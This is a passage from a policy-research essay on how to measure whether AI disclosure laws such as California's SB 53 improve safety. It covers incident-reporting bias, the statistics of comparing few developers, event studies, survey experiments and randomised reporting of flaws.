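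### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, identify three mistakes in laws that require developers to disclose their training data. They call the first a specification gap: the required information doesn't serve the law's purpose. California's AB 2013, for instance, requires developers to say whether their training data includes personal information, but it doesn't give people the right to search that data, which they would need to find out whether a company used their own. A safety rule would have the same gap if it aimed to show how dangerous a stolen model would be but required only results from tests run with safeguards in place.

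The second is an enforcement gap, where nobody makes sure that companies publish what they should or that it is true. Shen and colleagues use American food labels as a warning, because AI researchers often propose "nutrition labels" for AI. In 1994 federal regulators sampled food products and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, but they later stopped these random checks. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it, and the penalty under the state law most likely to apply is at most $2,500 per violation. Training data is especially hard to check from outside, since a model may never repeat most of the text it learned from. Outsiders can test some safety claims more easily by trying the released model.

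Even accurate information may not lead companies to behave better, a problem Shen and colleagues call an impact gap. Readers may not understand the information, or every competing product may have the same fault. Companies may also respond in ways lawmakers didn't intend. When American food makers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalised for declaring too much than too little. An AI developer could similarly warn that all its models might help someone make a biological weapon. The warning would be hard to prove false, but it wouldn't help anyone identify the models that really could.

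## How could the effect on AI safety be measured?

The most convincing test of a disclosure rule would be to apply it to a random half of frontier developers and later compare their safety with that of the other half. No legislature has done this, and the state laws cover nearly all the large American developers at once. Researchers therefore have few companies to study and hardly any to compare them with.

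Counting catastrophes won't show whether a disclosure law works. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year and the law halves it. The chance of getting through ten years without one is then 95% instead of 90%, so a decade without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the law worked. Researchers have to study milder and more common outcomes. But they know about many of these only because developers disclosed them, and the law changes what developers disclose.

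### More reports, fewer accidents

The number of incidents that developers report is the number that happen multiplied by the share they report. Suppose developers have 100 incidents in a year and report 10% of them. After a law requires reporting, they have 50 incidents a year and report 60%. Reports rise from 10 to 30 although incidents have halved.

Companies seem to report only a very small share of AI incidents voluntarily. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with companies' filings to the SEC. Of the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after, the companies had reported only 33. A law that made them report every incident could therefore multiply the number of reported incidents many times over without any change in safety.

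The databases rely on news coverage, so they miss incidents that no journalist noticed and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. A reporting law could also distort the incident counts by giving journalists more to write about.

Percentages can mislead as well. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the share of incidents involving a type of risk the company had never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But the number of such incidents stayed at roughly 25 to 35 a quarter. The share fell because incidents of disclosed types rose from about 20 a quarter in 2021 to about 70. Companies were warning investors about more risks, which doesn't show that they had reduced any of them. Similarly, after the SEC issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies disclosed cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and their warnings became a poorer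 guide to later breaches.

Annual reports contain even less information about actual accidents. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in such reports, found only five passages describing incidents that AI had caused.

Researchers could estimate how many incidents a company has by comparing its reports with a second, independent list. Suppose outside monitors find 50 incidents at a company, and the company has reported 20 of them. That suggests it reports about 40% of its incidents, so if it has reported 40 in all, the true number is around 100. Researchers could repeat the calculation after a law takes effect to see whether the estimated total, not just the reported number, has changed. The estimate will be too low if both lists tend to include the same conspicuous incidents, and both may miss most of what happens with models used only inside the company.

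### What could outsiders measure?

Some outcomes depend less on what the developer chooses to say.

| Outcome | How to measure it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of released models | Independent evaluators run the same unpublished tests on every model | Internal models, theft of weights, and dangers that nobody tests for |
| Time spent on testing | Evaluators record how many days they had with the final version before release | Whether the tests were any good, and testing that the company did alone |
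| Response to reported flaws | Whoever reported the flaw checks when it stops working | Flaws that nobody reported, and fixes that stop only one version of an attack |
| Strength of written promises | Researchers compare successive versions of safety frameworks | Whether the company keeps the promises |

Testing time should count from when evaluators receive the final version of the model, since three weeks of testing an early version may reveal little about the one customers get. The twenty business days that the EU recommends are a convenient benchmark. But a developer that delays a release for commercial reasons could also appear to have tested the model for longer.

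Response times for flaws in ordinary software can serve as a baseline. *SoK* (2026), a review of how AI is changing the search for software flaws, looked at 1,417 security advisories. In every year from 2016 to 2026, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days. These medians cover only flaws that the vendor fixed, so a company that fixed easy flaws within a week and ignored the rest would appear to respond quickly. The share of all reported flaws fixed within, say, 90 days would be a fairer measure.

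Response times can also change because the mix of reports changes. In 2026, Google took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix problems that outsiders reported in its Chrome browser, but only 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. If the share of reports from AI systems grew, and these were still fixed faster, the overall response time would fall even if engineers worked no faster.

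Many AI companies offer no clear way to report a flaw. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 64% had a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, but only 18% explicitly recognised AI vulnerabilities. Response times at the companies with channels may not be representative of the others. According to Kodama and Chen, signatories of the Code of Practice must send European officials a final report within 60 days of resolving a serious incident, including its causes and any corrective measures. These reports will give officials better data, but outside researchers would need access to them.

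### Before and after a law

Difference-in-differences needs a group that the rule doesn't cover. Developers below the revenue threshold in the state laws could in principle be that group, but they are smaller and have less to spend on safety. The different start dates in California, New York and Illinois don't help much either, because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere, whereas a fracking well is in one state. If California's law made a model safer in 2026, New Yorkers would have benefited a year before their own law began.

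Developers that have used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations to train a model fall under the EU's rules but not the American ones, so they are another possible comparison group. But they already report to European officials, so comparing against them can't show what would happen with no disclosure rules.

Researchers could instead compare different risks within the same company. SB 53 covers help with biological weapons but not sexual images of real people. Suppose a developer's models fail 20% of tests for each risk before the law, then 10% of the weapons tests and 15% of the image tests afterwards. Weapons failures fell by 5 percentage points more than image failures, so the law would appear to have reduced them by 5 points. But if the law led the company to move engineers from images to weapons, it affected the image results too. Without the law, both rates might have fallen to 12%. In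 that case, the law reduced weapons failures by only 2 points and increased image failures by 3.

The closest thing to a before-and-after study of SB 53 is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks to see how openly the developers revised them. For each important change, Zhu checked whether the company's own explanation would tell a reader that this promise had changed, and in which direction. By that standard, readers would have missed 64% of the changes. If the explanation only had to mention the general type of promise, they would have missed 30%. Three-quarters of the changes to existing promises weakened, removed or relocated them, and companies were less likely to identify a weakening than a strengthening.

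The strict figure was 60% for three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for five revisions after it. Zhu doesn't claim that the law made companies more secretive, and the increase doesn't show that it did, partly because Meta, Microsoft and Naver appear only in the later group. Of the two companies in both groups, Anthropic rose from 56% to 67% and Google DeepMind fell from 75% to 48%. Language models also did much of the coding, with no second human coder, though repeated runs gave similar overall results. Even a company that explained every change fully could be weakening its safeguards.

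### Eight developers, seventy arrangements

With so few companies, chance alone can easily produce an impressive difference. A permutation test shows how easily. Suppose a rule covers 4 of 8 comparable developers, and their scores on an outside safety test improve as follows:

- covered developers: 9, 7, 6 and 4 points
- other developers: 5, 3, 2 and 1 points

If the rule had no effect, each developer would have improved by the same amount whether or not the rule covered it. We can therefore count how many of the 70 ways of choosing 4 covered developers from 8 give the covered group a total improvement of at least 26 points. Two do, the actual arrangement and the one that replaces the developer that improved by 4 points with the one that improved by 5. The one-sided p-value, the chance of a result at least this favourable if the rule did nothing, is 2/70, or about 0.03.

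If the covered developers had been the four that improved most, the p-value would have been 1/70, or about 0.014, the lowest possible value. If the fourth covered developer had improved by 3 points and an uncovered one by 4, the p-value would have been 4/70, or about 0.06, above the usual limit of 0.05.

| Developers | Covered by the rule | Possible arrangements | Smallest one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
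| 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 6 | 3 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 3 | 56 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 |
| 12 | 6 | 924 | 0.001 |

If a rule covers 3 of 6 developers, the test can reach a p-value of 0.05 only if every covered developer does better than every other developer. A rule that works well could still fail this test because one careful company happened not to be covered.

Zhu had this problem when he compared three revisions that companies explained in prose with five they explained in itemised lists. Readers would have missed 70% of the changes in the first group and 61% in the second, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

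Testing more models from each developer makes each company's score more reliable, but it doesn't add ways to divide the companies into covered and uncovered groups. Eighty models from eight developers still give only eight companies to compare. Measuring more outcomes makes a false positive more likely. If a rule had no effect, the chance of a perfect result would be 1 in 70 for one outcome, but about 13% for at least one of ten unrelated outcomes, so it is important to choose the main outcome in advance.

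The test also assumes that the rule was equally likely to cover any four of the eight companies. Real laws apply to the largest companies, which might have improved faster anyway. A low p-value makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out that the covered companies would have improved faster without the rule.

### Watching the market

Event studies look at what happens just after a disclosure, so they don't need a comparison group of developers. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found that AI incidents at five American financial firms cost them an average of 21.04% of their share value in the short term, relative to what would be expected from market movements. Shares in the wider industry lost 0.13% over three days. One firm can skew an average of five, since one fall of 85% and four of 5% would produce about the same figure.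 The study also covers only accidents at companies in one industry, so it doesn't show how investors react when an AI developer publishes a bad test result.

The two most obvious developers to study, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no publicly traded shares when Allmendinger and colleagues did their research. A researcher could study a listed partner's share price instead, but the effect would be hard to detect. If a disclosure reduced a developer's value by 5%, and a stake in that developer made up 5% of the partner's value, the partner's shares should fall by only 0.25%, which ordinary daily movements would easily hide.

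Timing is another difficulty, because developers usually publish a system card on the day they release a model, so good news about capability could hide the effect of bad news about safety. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) used releases by five frontier developers as its main events, and found that the extra return on shares sensitive to AI was larger around releases. An unscheduled announcement, such as OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face, is a better event to study.

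A fall in a developer's share price after a safety scandal might also reflect the expected cost of new rules rather than investors' views on safety. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) built measures of AI risk from financial news and found that investors treated the types of risk differently. Peaks in news about AI risk came mostly from developments in regulation and policy.

Studying customers and staff would be more direct. Researchers could compare daily use of a developer's models with use of its rivals' models before and after a bad report, or count resignations and job applications. The companies hold most of this data, though cloud platforms that sell several developers' models could supply some of it.

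### Would people choose a safer chatbot?

Survey experiments solve the problem of small samples because researchers can randomise thousands of people instead of a handful of companies. Several recent experiments come close to testing whether safety information changes what people choose.

In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, of which three, six or nine were bad. Some saw no information about the systems, while others saw accuracy scores, which exposed two-thirds of the bad ones. The scores helped people choose better systems but didn't change how often they used AI. In a small group that got complete information, people delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of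 the time.

So people used a simple label, even an incomplete one. But they earned money for correct answers, so a bad system cost them money. The experiment did not test whether they would have given up a useful system to protect a stranger.

*Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) offers a better template for that question. Its participants chose between two fictional AI models with the same name. One group saw only performance ratings. The other also saw an energy grade from A to G, so it had to weigh performance against environmental impact. A researcher could replace the energy grade with a grade for how well each model resists misuse.

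Other studies stop further from an actual choice about safety:

- Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered an experiment in which about 5,000 Americans would each make ten choices between AI assistants. The features they listed were the provider, performance, access and price, but not safety, and they had posted no results when they last updated the registration in January 2026.
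- *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) randomly told some participants how an AI system had failed, then asked how likely such a failure was. It measured what people believed, not what they would do about it.
- *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of proposed rules, which differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation and whether government or companies were in charge. That reveals which rules people prefer, but not whether they would vote against an official who failed to enforce one.
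- *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers and members of the public to imagine working at a company whose model had feelings. Support for the project was about one point higher on a five-point scale when the company had safeguards against the model's suffering than when it had none.

The last of these comes closest to testing how staff might react, and the difference was large. But it concerned the welfare of the AI system rather than danger to people, and saying you support a project less is much easier than resigning from it.

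A more useful experiment would let people choose a chatbot they then had to use, and would vary the chatbots' safety grades and whether their faults endangered the user or somebody else. To study voting, it could describe two candidates for attorney general and their positions on taxes and crime, and say that one of them had ignored a developer's broken promise.

To estimate the pressure on a developer, researchers would also need to know how many customers see the information outside the experiment. Suppose a bad grade makes 6% of participants switch, but only 20% of real customers ever notice it. The developer would lose 1.2% of its customers. If its customers brought in $5 billion a year, that would be $60 million in revenue, which might be enough to justify the $30 million safeguard in the earlier example. Researchers couldn't tell from a survey of customers whether the company would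 then build the safeguard or work on its grade.

### Reporting flaws at random

Researchers can experiment on developers too, if they randomise flaws instead of companies. They could collect 200 verified flaws in released AI products and report all of them privately. For a random half, they would also announce a date for publishing the flaw. Three months later, testers who didn't know which flaws were in which group would check whether each one could still be reproduced. This resembles the Weibo experiment on Chinese polluters, and it would measure companies' actions rather than their written statements. No published study appears to have tried it on AI developers. The audits of face-analysis software came closest, but the researchers didn't choose at random which companies to name.

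Suppose companies fixed 40 of the 100 private faults and 60 of the 100 that the researchers planned to publish. If the faults were independent, a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a reporting system for AI flaws, notes that some vulnerabilities affect many models and developers at once. If the 200 faults were ten examples each of 20 underlying weaknesses, and companies fixed or ignored each weakness as a whole, the experiment would contain only 20 independent cases, and the same difference could easily arise by chance.

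Shared weaknesses could also make the experiment understate the effect of publicity. When one developer learns that a fault will become public, its rivals may fix the same fault in their own models, including models in the private group. Researchers could reduce this problem by putting all examples of a weakness in the same group. The experiment could also overstate the effect, if a company's engineers fix the faults that are about to become public and leave the private ones for later. Comparing whole companies would avoid that, but the sample would again be small, except among the hundreds of smaller firms that build products on frontier models.

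Researchers also couldn't responsibly threaten to publish a working method for making a biological weapon, so they would have to use milder faults, such as a chatbot that reveals private data. Companies may respond differently to faults that are more dangerous or cost more to fix.
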